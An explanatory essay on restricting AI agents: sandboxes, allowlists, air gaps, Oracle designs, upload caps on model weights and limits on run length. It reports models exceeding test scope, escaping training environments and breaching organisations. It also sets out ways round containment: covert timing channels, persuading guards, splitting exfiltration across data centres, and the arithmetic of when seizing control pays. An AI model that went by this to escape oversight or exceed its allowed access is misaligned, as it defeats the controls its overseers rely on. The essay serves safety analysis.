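# Restricting what an AI can do: limits on connection, running time and action, off-switches, and their costs

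## What does it mean to restrict an AI's action space?

Restricting an AI's action space means placing external limits on what it can do, without trying to change its goals. Employers often limit people in the same way, such as by giving a new bookkeeper a login for the invoices but not for the bank account. Computer scientists worked on the same idea for ordinary programs in the early 1970s, and since the 1990s writers on AI have argued over whether such limits could contain a machine more capable than the people guarding it.

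An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually by using software tools. For example, an agent that handles invoices for a small company might have access to the mailbox, the accounting program and the bank. When an invoice arrives, the agent can read it, draft a payment for a clerk to approve, or send the payment itself. These three actions are part of its *action space*, the set of all actions open to an agent at a given moment. The full set is much larger because it includes every message the agent can send, such as an email urging the clerk to hurry a payment through.

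A *restriction* is any limit people impose from outside that removes actions from the agent's action space without changing its goals. For example, if the company withholds the bank password, the agent can no longer send the payment, but its goals stay the same.

That matters most when the agent is *misaligned*, meaning that it has goals or tendencies that differ from what its developers or users intend. Nothing sinister has to be going on. Suppose the developers trained the invoice agent on a score that counted invoices closed per day. It may then tend to close invoices, including ones the company doesn't owe. ("Goal" is shorthand here for whatever ranking of outcomes best predicts the agent's choices. The argument doesn't need there to be a desire behind the ranking.)

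### The set A and the smaller set A′

Write A for the action space and V(a) for the value of an action a by the agent's own goals. The simplest model of an agent picks the action in A with the highest V. A restriction leaves a smaller set A′, and every action in A′ was already in A, so

max V(a) over A′ ≤ max V(a) over A.

This step holds no matter whose values V stands for, so the same inequality holds for U(a), the value of the action to the company. Removing options never improves the best one available, either for the agent or for the people it works for.

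Restricting the agent's actions can still improve the company's outcome, because the agent chooses by V, while U measures how good the result is for the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty invoices arrive one morning and a few match no order the company placed.

| Action | Value by the agent's goals (V) | Value to the company (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Read and sort the invoices | 1 | 2 |
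| Draft payments for the clerk to approve | 4 | 6 |
| Send payment for invoices that match an order | 7 | 9 |
| Send payment for every invoice | 10 | −20 |

With all four actions open, the agent pays everything and the company ends up at −20. If the bank blocks any payment without a matching order, this removes only the action in the last row. The agent then takes its second choice, and the company gets 9. That is the most the company could get from any action in A, so it loses nothing by the restriction.

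If the company instead disconnects the agent from the bank altogether, that removes the last two rows, so the agent drafts payments and the company gets 6. This is far better than −20 but 3 less than the company got with the narrower restriction. That difference of 3 is a *usefulness cost*, which is what a restriction takes away in tasks completed, time, money or human effort.

If the agent has the company's own values, so that V equals U, it picks the third row on its own. Blocking unmatched payments then changes nothing, and disconnecting the bank loses 3 for no gain. In this model, then, a restriction helps only when the agent would otherwise have chosen badly, and the people who set the limits often can't tell in advance whether it would.

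The model is crude. It assumes that the remaining actions keep their value, which isn't always true, since customers may trust an agent with more work because it can't touch the bank. It also covers only a single moment, whereas what an agent does today can change which actions it has tomorrow. An agent that asks the clerk for the bank password, and gets it, can send the payment again. It may have a reason to ask, because its best action scores 4 without the bank connection and would still score 10 with it. This is a small case of an *incentive to seek control*, an agent's reason to gain resources, keep running or remove limits when doing so helps it reach some other goal. The main criticism of restrictions is that they leave this incentive unchanged.

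### What connection limits, time limits and off-switches remove

A *connection limit* restricts which systems or people an AI can reach. It rules out every action that can only take effect through the closed channel, including harmless actions and ones nobody had thought of. Developers often impose one by running the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that restricts a program's access to files, networks and other programs. A *bandwidth limit* caps how much information can pass into or out of an AI system in a given time. It leaves the channel open but prevents actions that need to move a lot of data. The invoice agent could still report the day's total to the accountant, but it could not send the customer database anywhere in an afternoon.

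A *time limit* caps how long an AI runs, or how many actions it takes, before it stops or asks a human. It leaves each individual action available but rules out long plans. An agent with three options at every step has 59,049 possible plans of ten steps and only 81 of four. A four-step limit therefore prevents harm that takes ten steps in a row, along with any useful job of the same length. A related device is the *episode*, one bounded run of an agent, after which the developers' system gives the agent its final score and resets it.

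An *off-switch* is any mechanism people can use to halt an AI, from a software stop order to cutting the power. It leaves A unchanged until someone uses it, and then, if it works, it removes every action from A. Its protection therefore depends on a person or a monitoring program noticing trouble in time, whereas a disconnected network cable protects without anyone noticing trouble.

### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

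In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the standard distinction between *capability control* methods such as these, which limit what an AI can do, and *motivation selection* methods, which shape its goals. In the terms above, capability control works mostly on A and motivation selection mostly on V. Bostrom held that methods of either kind have to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. Afterwards, according to a summary published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, it may be impossible to constrain the system at all.

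Bostrom grouped a varied set of methods under capability control, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* explains with short examples. *Boxing* minimizes interaction between the AI and the outside world. *Stunting* limits the AI's abilities or the information it gets. *Tripwires* test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. *Incentive methods* arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own goals.

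Incentive methods fit poorly in that group because they remove nothing from A. They change an action's consequences, so that the same goals rank the actions differently. Suppose the accounting program reopens every wrongly paid invoice the same evening and subtracts it from the agent's count. Paying everything might then be worth 5 to the agent instead of 10, and it would choose the third row with all four still available.

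In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, separates a system's internal properties, its objectives and capabilities, from its external circumstances. Within those circumstances, he distinguishes options from incentives. Controlling options determines what a system could do "even if it tried". For example, a system on a computer without internet access can't do certain kinds of hacking. Controlling incentives determines which of the available options make sense given the system's objectives. An AI might be able to impersonate a human but refrain because it expects to be caught and to be worse off as a result.

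His example is a contractor called Bob, who works for money and has no particular loyalty to his employer. The employer pays Bob to give him a reason to do the job, and keeps him out of the company bank account, which is option control. Legal and social penalties reduce his incentive to steal even if he could. How well all this works depends on how capable Bob is. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without the employer knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the penalties would deter him less.

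Restrictions are what Carlsmith calls option control. They closely match what Bostrom calls boxing, and they also match his tripwires when those shut the AI down. Stunting is a borderline case, because withholding information from an agent limits it from outside, while training it to be bad at hacking changes the agent itself.

In a later essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith says an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue one. Developers can therefore try to remove the rogue option or make it less likely to succeed, and they can also make the cooperative option more attractive. In the invoice table, that means removing the 10 or raising the 7 above it. Within the first approach, he separates oversight, meaning the parts of the AI's environment that notice and respond to bad behaviour (like guards in a prison), from fixed barriers (like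 its bars).

Carlsmith's main worry about restricting options is what he calls superhuman strategies: ways of gaining power that humans could not have thought of beforehand, or could not recognise as a problem while they were under way. The company in the example could block the fourth action because the table had a row for it, but the table would lack rows for some of the actions open to a much more capable agent. He concludes that option control is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people will probably need a mature science of controlling motivations as well.

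That seems right to me as far as it concerns lists of forbidden actions.

Closing a whole channel works better than banning specific actions, because it also blocks actions that nobody thought of. But whoever closes the channels has to know where they all are, a difficulty that predates the debate about AI.

### Early work on confinement

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how to run a program that one doesn't trust. In his commercial example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else owns, and the program may secretly pass the data to its owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that confinement is a constraint people can impose when a program runs, rather than a property of the program itself. He did not promise that a program that works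 unconfined will still work when confined.

A program could be confined by preventing it from calling any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because it rules out even harmless-looking requests to the operating system, which can carry a signal. The bill for the service can also leak information, and the service's owner has to see it. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. Information can also leak through what Lampson named covert channels, which were not designed to carry it, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking them would take too many resources, he suggested limiting their bandwidth.

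Lampson's untrusted program had a human owner outside. Twenty years later, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, considered a confined program that was itself intelligent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) was answering Eric Drexler's argument that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or binding them with rules. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. When one side thinks a million times faster, five years for the prisoner take less than three minutes outside.

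This is a thought experiment and proves nothing about any actual system. It limits the prisoner's data but not the prisoner's time to think. A cap on that time, measured in the prisoner's own hours, would remove much of the advantage of speed. But the argument also assumes that the masters want the advice and will act on it, which a cap would not change. Vinge expected that any binding rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior, and that competition would favour more dangerous machines.

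The peer-reviewed paper *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies the *Oracle*, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. This restriction leaves the AI one kind of action, but A′ can still be enormous. An Oracle that may only answer yes or no has two actions, while one that may write a hundred characters, using just the alphabet and a space, has more than 10^143. The paper reviews various methods of control and concludes that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason, given in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), is that most Oracles would be motivated to gain more control over the world and could use their answers to do so.

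## How can an AI's connection to the outside world be limited?

An AI is useful only if people can receive its output, so every connection limit leaves some channel open. Methods range from allowing access only to approved websites and tools, to running the AI in a sandbox without a network or giving it stored copies of the web, to keeping its computer physically disconnected from all networks. They differ in what can still get through and in how much a single setup mistake can weaken them.

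### Lists of permitted sites and tools

The mildest connection limit is an *allowlist*, a list of the sites, programs and accounts an agent may use. A separate program checks each of the agent's requests against the list and refuses requests for anything not on it. A *blocklist* refuses only what is on it. A forgotten entry is easier to notice on an allowlist. If the company in the invoice example leaves out the tax office, the agent fails to file a form and somebody complains. With a blocklist that omits a file-sharing site, the agent could upload the customer database there, and nothing would look broken.

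Some consumer products already let users limit an AI's connections. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps their user chooses to connect. A user who connects a mailbox but not a bank account limits the agent in the same way as a company that withholds its bank password.

A short allowlist doesn't necessarily restrict an agent much, because it allows everything the permitted tools can do. If the only entry is an email account, the agent can still write to anyone with an email address, which is a few billion people. A page on a permitted site can also contain text written to mislead AI agents that visit it.

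Something other than the agent also has to enforce the list. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an evaluation in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag". The written task listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI left the live internet on so that the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. OpenAI reports that AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. The written scope was only an instruction, so it did not reduce the set of actions available to the agents. A program that refused connections to every out-of-scope address would have reduced it, but would also have made the test less like a real attack.

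### Sandboxes without a network

OpenAI runs its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud. A virtual computer is a program that imitates a whole machine, with its own disk and memory. The model writes a command, such as one to edit a presentation, and the sandbox runs it and returns the result as text. If the developers have switched off the sandbox's network, a command to fetch a web page returns an error.

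A sandbox usually needs some outside connections. An agent that writes software has to install other people's software packages, and OpenAI used to let sandboxes without internet access reach a third-party service that supplied them. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI reduced these connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service and gained limited forms of internet access through them. OpenAI says it has since patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

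This is Lampson's objection to total isolation, applied to a modern data centre. The services look like routine upkeep, and people listing the channels tend to think of them last.

Engineers respond by putting several barriers in a row. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company designed its new controls so that a single compromised workload or supporting service would not be enough to give access to the internet. OpenAI also said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in force when nobody is using them.

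### When somebody leaves a connection open

A sandbox can also fail because it was set up wrongly, without any AI having to defeat it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations of their hacking ability (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations, some of which dated back to April, were misconfigured, so the models could reach real systems. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

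An environment left open by accident is hard to notice because it still works well. Such a mistake is also likely to happen somewhere in a large organisation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that training needs access to many resources and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

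Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory runs 1,000 environments and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong setting that leaves it connected. The chance that at least one is connected is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If every environment has a second barrier that fails as often as the first and independently of it, the chance that at least one environment has both barriers open falls to about 0.1%. That independence is doubtful, because a team that copies its settings from a faulty template may well copy the fault into both barriers, in which case the second adds very little protection.

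An easy precaution is to have a program try to reach the internet from inside every environment before a run, and to cancel the run if it succeeds. This would catch an ordinary open connection, but not a route that the people who wrote the check hadn't thought of.

### An offline copy of the web

An agent can practise browsing without internet access if developers give it an offline copy of part of the web. They save and index web pages in advance and store them inside the isolated environment, where the agent can search them and follow links between them. The copy doesn't make the environment more isolated, but it restores some of what the agent could do with a connection, which makes it easier for a laboratory to keep the network off.

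On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, which it considers unnecessary for training and for most testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world". The models keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), and they may exchange messages only with approved agents.

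The offline copy was already in use before the security incident on 20 September, judging by OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces. That day, a model in training used a misconfiguration to get outside the copy. OpenAI paused its frontier training, strengthened the containment and resumed on 1 October. The incident is therefore evidence about how well the offline copy contained models. Some press coverage, including The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, instead presented offline training as a plan that followed the incident.

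OpenAI's stated reasons were the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. In other words, it can't yet rely on unreleased models to stay within bounds, on its monitors to catch them in time, or on other people's servers to withstand them. OpenAI also said that models in development may not have completed their safety training, which is one reason to hold them to a stricter rule than the models customers use.

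OpenAI intends to keep the block until it has adequate safeguards against unreleased models taking unapproved actions online, Business Standard reports. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company's standard, which is that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". The word "always" makes this standard demanding, but "arbitrary" leaves room for narrow connections like the ones for logging. Outsiders have no test for either word, so OpenAI will judge when the condition is met.

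TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that, before resuming, OpenAI looked for failures by having teams of agents built on its most capable hacking models attack the environments. The test used hundreds of billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect, and OpenAI ran the test itself. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws and ways out of the virtual computers. Network isolation also does not close every channel between agents.

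TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI also admits complete isolation isn't feasible at present, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, and that more powerful models may find weaknesses today's models missed. OpenAI therefore keeps running these attacks, and now includes the results in its *safety cases*, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether a training run can go ahead.

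An offline copy gives the model all the content of the saved pages, including any information about breaking into computers, unless the developers remove it. The trained model also leaves the isolated environment at the end and may then be used with access to the live web, even if it had none during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, assigns sandboxes to the research phase, alignment tests and close monitoring to models used inside the company, and protections against misuse and misalignment to released models.

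TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. InfoCom describes the step as a restriction on its newest models' access to the open internet and says it began two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The restriction is sensible because the damage from Anthropic's misconfigured settings occurred during evaluations. If live access is off everywhere, a wrong setting in one evaluation exposes less.

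### Physical separation

A computer with an *air gap* has no cable or radio link to any outside network. People carry data in and out by hand, usually on disks. This prevents the problem in the misconfigured evaluation, because there is no link for a wrong setting to turn on.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that the term "airgap" is underspecified and underplays the compromises needed for services that are connected by nature. OpenAI prefers flexible network isolation that lets AI systems work offline, separated from untrusted networks. OpenAI sells a connected service, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But its point about vagueness is fair, because a data centre is itself a network of many thousands of machines and somebody has to decide where the gap runs. An air gap around a training cluster would also mean stationing research teams at the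 site, and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has questioned whether the extra security would be worth the expense.

Disks, repair staff, software updates and the AI's answers still cross an air gap. Suppose the invoice agent ran on a computer with no network and printed a list of payments each morning, and the clerk made those payments without checking them. The company's money would go to whatever accounts were on the list. The air gap would remove almost nothing from the agent's action space, because the clerk would connect it to the bank.

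It is hard to say how easily an AI could exploit this. Armstrong and O'Rourke note in their 2017 paper that people have played informal games in which one person plays a confined Oracle and tries to persuade another to release it. The Oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. Games between volunteers are weak evidence about a real laboratory with procedures and colleagues, but they are some evidence that a guard who knows the danger might still be persuaded.

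### Answers of n bits

One response is to restrict the answers themselves. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so an Oracle limited to n bits can choose among only 2^n answers. With one bit, it can answer yes or no. With 20 bits, it can choose among 1,048,576 answers, which is enough to encode arbitrary text only up to four characters long, if the text uses just the 26 letters and a space.

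The number of possible answers matters because people may want to consider in advance what each one could lead to. At one minute per answer, checking both possible one-bit answers would take two minutes, while checking the roughly one million possible 20-bit answers would take 728 days without a break. People could still vet a list that long without checking each answer, for instance by having the Oracle pick from a catalogue of a million spare parts, where no entry is likely to persuade anyone of anything.

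An Oracle limited to yes or no can also convey information through the timing of its answer. If it can choose which second of a given minute to reply in, and somebody can see the clock, it has 2 × 60 = 120 distinguishable replies, or almost seven bits instead of one. Releasing every answer at a fixed hour removes the extra bits. Timing is a small covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and there may be others.

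Armstrong and O'Rourke base their *low-bandwidth Oracle* on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escape earns it the highest possible reward, and at least one output it could produce would lead to its escape. Its users therefore allow only answers from a list that excludes every such output. If they want more general answers, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. I think this estimate is the weakest step in the design, because nobody knows how to make it with any confidence.

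In their example the question is which of the companies in L will see its shares perform best over the next week. The users read the answer, act on it, wait for the week to pass, and give the Oracle the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the named company o actually achieved. With five companies, naming the best one earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The episode then ends. The Oracle has to care only about the reward for this one answer, because an Oracle that cared about many questions together could give a series of answers that are each harmless and dangerous in combination.

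The same problem arises with several Oracles. Suppose the users trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and a second Oracle for the other half. Each chooses among 32 messages that the users consider safe, but nobody has judged the 1,024 combinations. The split is safe if the users can check the first half on its own, because they can then reward the first Oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and benefit from the result. The design therefore suits questions that break into small parts which people can verify one at a time.

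A bandwidth limit also does not limit the consequences of an answer. A single bit could approve a faulty reactor design, although people would have had to produce the design themselves. Because users read the answer before the outcome is known, the Oracle can also influence the outcome. If it predicts that a company's shares will rise, investors may rush to buy them, and that alone may make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle gives an answer.

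### The counterfactual Oracle

Their other design removes the Oracle's reward for influencing readers and allows answers of any length. After the Oracle writes its answer, there is a small probability of an *erasure event*. If one occurs, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the Oracle's accuracy. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets a reward of 0 and the system shuts it down before anyone reads the answer.

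Write F for the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and o for the Oracle's answer. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the Oracle reports its true expectation. A common one is −(F − o)². Its expected value is −Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)², where 𝔼(F) is the expected value of F and Var(F) its variance. In an erasure the Oracle can't affect F, so the best it can do is to make the second term zero by answering with its expectation. And because the reward counts only in an erasure, what it reports is 𝔼(F | E), the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer earns it nothing, since people read answers only in the cases where the reward is already fixed at 0.

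Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed base profit. When the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the profit the Oracle had predicted. For a company with a base profit of 6, the counterfactual Oracle learns to predict 6, which is correct if nobody reads the prediction. If people do read it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is 1.8 too low.

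An Oracle that earned its reward for being right in public would do something else. It would look for a prediction p that makes itself true:

p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5.

The Oracle would announce 10.5 and the company would earn 10.5, so the Oracle would have a perfect record, but it would also have pushed the profit up by three quarters. The counterfactual Oracle's public predictions are less accurate because it doesn't do this.

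For some questions, people want that kind of inaccuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an Oracle asked to identify future risks, where the ideal prediction is one that people read and then prevent from coming true. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the *planning world*, the model the system uses to work out its answer, so users never have to throw away a real answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supports the basic argument with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world doesn't affect the Oracle's reward, so the Oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

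The original design is slow to train because the Oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, people must ask about 100,000 questions for the Oracle to learn from 1,000. The design also restricts what people can ask. A question about whether a medical treatment works gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment anyway after an erasure. Users also must not ask a second Oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first Oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring system must also be secure against manipulation.

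More fundamentally, the counterfactual design leaves the Oracle able to send any dangerous message and relies on it having nothing to gain by doing so. This works only if the Oracle pursues the reward its designers defined. If training had given it another goal, such as continuing to run after the episode, it could still write a manipulative answer. A low-bandwidth Oracle with the same fault could choose only from a short list of answers. The experiment shows that the scoring rule works as intended, but it can't test this risk, because a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons was never going to acquire such a goal.

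Neither design is of much direct use for today's agents. A page of computer code holds far more than 20 bits, and most users want the agent to carry out the work as well as predict its result.

### Caps on the data that leaves a data centre

The same counting argument applies on a much larger scale to protecting a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights to another computer can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A model that copied itself out would also escape all of those restrictions, including the off-switch. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* therefore makes protecting the weights central to its security work.

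Weights are very large files compared with the text that customers receive. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research therefore proposed that developers cap the total amount of data that can leave their servers. An attacker might then be unable to get the weights out even after taking complete control of the servers. Separate equipment that the servers can't reconfigure has to enforce the cap.

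If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 200 days, even if the thief uses the entire allowance and customers get nothing. Whether normal business fits under the cap depends on the number of customers. The figures below assume that each customer receives 10 kilobytes of text a day, roughly three pages.

| Daily cap | Days needed to copy 2 terabytes | Customers the cap can serve |
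|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 200 | 1 million |
| 100 gigabytes | 20 | 10 million |
| 1 terabyte | 2 | 100 million |

A service with a million customers barely fits under the strictest cap. A service with a hundred million sends out as much data as the model's weights contain every two days, so a single cap on all its traffic offers little protection. Images make this worse, because a one-megabyte image uses as much of the allowance as the text for a hundred customers.

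Developers can improve these figures by compressing the text before it leaves, or by giving each data centre its own cap. But a thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, and accepts a slightly worse copy, would need 50 days instead of 200. And if ten data centres each hold the weights under a 10-gigabyte cap, a thief who has got into all of them can take a different tenth from each and finish in 20 days. The cap works best for a model that only the laboratory's own staff use, because little data needs to leave. Unreleased models are often used this way, and they are also the ones OpenAI now keeps off the internet.

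In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put a preliminary version into practice as part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections for its more capable models. The report described limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the model weights. Unusual traffic alerts the security systems, which can then block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed. The cap therefore mainly delays theft, and a delay of 200 days is useful only if somebody is watching the traffic.

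A cap of this kind limits how many bytes can be sent, whatever they contain. It helps against a thief who disguises the weights as ordinary replies to customers, because disguised data still counts toward the limit. But it doesn't prevent harm that can be done with a short message. An email of a thousand characters takes up about a kilobyte, so a cap of 10 gigabytes a day leaves room for ten million of them.

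## What does a limit on running time or number of actions achieve?

A time limit helps prevent harm that takes long preparation, even if the agent sends very little data, but it does almost nothing to prevent harm that takes one step. Whether the agent has any reason to begin long preparation depends on how far into the future its goals extend, which a time limit doesn't change.

### The clock and the goal

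Suppose the invoice company stops its agent after 40 actions and starts a new run the next morning. The limit stops the agent whatever its goals are. But if the agent's goal is to close as many invoices as possible this year, it has a reason to do things on Monday that will help Tuesday's run, such as leaving a note with the bank password where that run will find it.

Suppose instead that the agent has no time limit, but training has given it a goal that covers only the present episode. Researchers call such a goal *myopic*, or short-sighted. The agent has no reason to leave the note, because it gains nothing from what happens on Tuesday, but it may still pay every invoice in the mailbox today.

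A limit on running time restricts what an AI can do, whereas myopia, which means caring only about the current episode, is a form of motivation selection. People easily confuse the two because the event that ends a training run usually also determines its score, and an agent that gets one score per episode seems to care only about that episode. Training doesn't guarantee that it does, because an agent that earned its scores by closing invoices may have acquired a general tendency to close invoices, including those that arrive after the episode ends.

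A limit on running time or number of actions is also much easier to check than a limit on how far ahead a goal reaches. Anyone can see whether the program stopped after 40 actions, but there is no equally simple test for the goal. Some designs need both limits, including the low-bandwidth Oracle and a boxed agent with episode-bound goals that researchers have proposed as a way to remove the incentive to resist control.

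### Why length matters

If an agent can choose among |A| actions at each of T steps, there are |A|^T possible sequences of actions. With 10 actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten, so doubling the length squares the number. A person who spent one second on each sequence could check all the five-step ones in about 28 hours, but would need about 317 years for the ten-step ones.

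Shortening a run leaves far fewer possible sequences of actions than banning one action does. If an agent chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps, there are 10 billion possible sequences. Banning one action leaves about 3.5 billion of them, or 35%. Allowing all ten actions but stopping the agent after five steps leaves 100,000 sequences, or 0.001% as many.

Most ten-step sequences are pointless, like opening the same email ten times. Banning the one dangerous action may do more good than any cap on the number of actions. The number of possible sequences mainly shows how soon it becomes impossible to check an agent's plans in advance.

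### A cap on unsupervised actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, Osogami (2025) proposes that governments regulate agents by how many actions they may take in a row without a human. Existing rules are based mostly on the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami objects that a training threshold misses the ability agents increasingly gain by computing for longer while they work.

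His proposal starts from an action space in which every action is harmless on its own under normal conditions. Developers can leave out obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from combinations of actions, especially sequences of thousands or millions that an agent has optimised towards a goal. The proposal therefore lets an agent take up to T actions on its own. If it hasn't finished by then, it may consult a human and continue under careful supervision.

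Regulators would raise the cap, T, gradually, accepting runs of T actions once there was enough evidence that all runs of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A developer would submit a description of the permitted actions, the proposed cap, the method for counting actions towards it, and the evidence from shorter runs. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other programs, and ignore the individual words of an agent's reasoning.

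Osogami concedes that the length of a sequence of actions is "not a direct proxy for risk". A single command that deletes a company's accounts does more harm than a thousand that sort its mail. He claims only that longer sequences let an agent achieve more, whether good or harmful, and that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length.

That is a reasonable claim, but how well the cap works depends on how actions are counted. An agent that writes a program to make a thousand payments, and then runs it, has arguably taken two actions. Osogami says it is an open question which actions should be counted. It would also be impossible to test all shorter sequences. With ten possible actions, there are a billion sequences of nine steps, so in practice the evidence would come from the runs that agents happened to choose.

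Stopping to consult a human also helps only if the human can see what is wrong. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz points out that relying on interruption assumes people can notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable, and can still prevent the worst. A clerk who reviews the invoice agent's work after every 40 actions will probably spot a payment to a stranger but could easily miss the note with the password.

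### When seizing control pays

A small calculation shows how the length of a run affects the incentive to seek control. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by doing its job. It can instead spend k steps seizing control of its surroundings, during which it earns nothing, and then earn r per step for the rest of the run, with r greater than 1. In a run of T steps, honest work earns T and seizing control earns r(T − k). Seizing control is better if

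r(T − k) > T, which means T > rk/(r − 1).

With k = 50 and r = 2, the threshold is 100 steps.

| Length of run (T) | Earned by honest work | Earned by seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 (not finished in time) |
| 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 300 |

Seizing control takes 50 steps, so a 40-step limit prevents it whatever the agent's goals are, provided each run starts from scratch. With an 80-step limit, the agent could seize control but would end up worse off if its goal ends with the episode. Safety then depends on the agent having such a goal and on the clock ending the run at 80 steps. If seizing control gives the agent control of the clock, it can extend the run, and doing so becomes worthwhile even for a myopic agent. The clock therefore has to run on equipment the agent can't reach, even after it has taken over everything else.

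The threshold depends heavily on k. When r = 2 it is always 2k, so an agent skilled enough to seize control in 5 steps profits from doing so in any run longer than 10. A limit that is safe for today's agent may therefore be far too long for a better one. A bigger prize matters less. With k = 50, raising r from 2 to 10 lowers the threshold from 100 to about 56, and no value of r can bring it below 50.

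If an attempt to seize control succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, pr replaces r in the formula. A success rate of 60% raises the threshold from 100 steps to 300. At 50% or less, the agent never gains by trying, however long the run. Good monitoring can therefore make up for a loose time limit, at least when the gain from seizing control is this small. With r = 10, people would have to stop nine attempts out of ten to get the same result.

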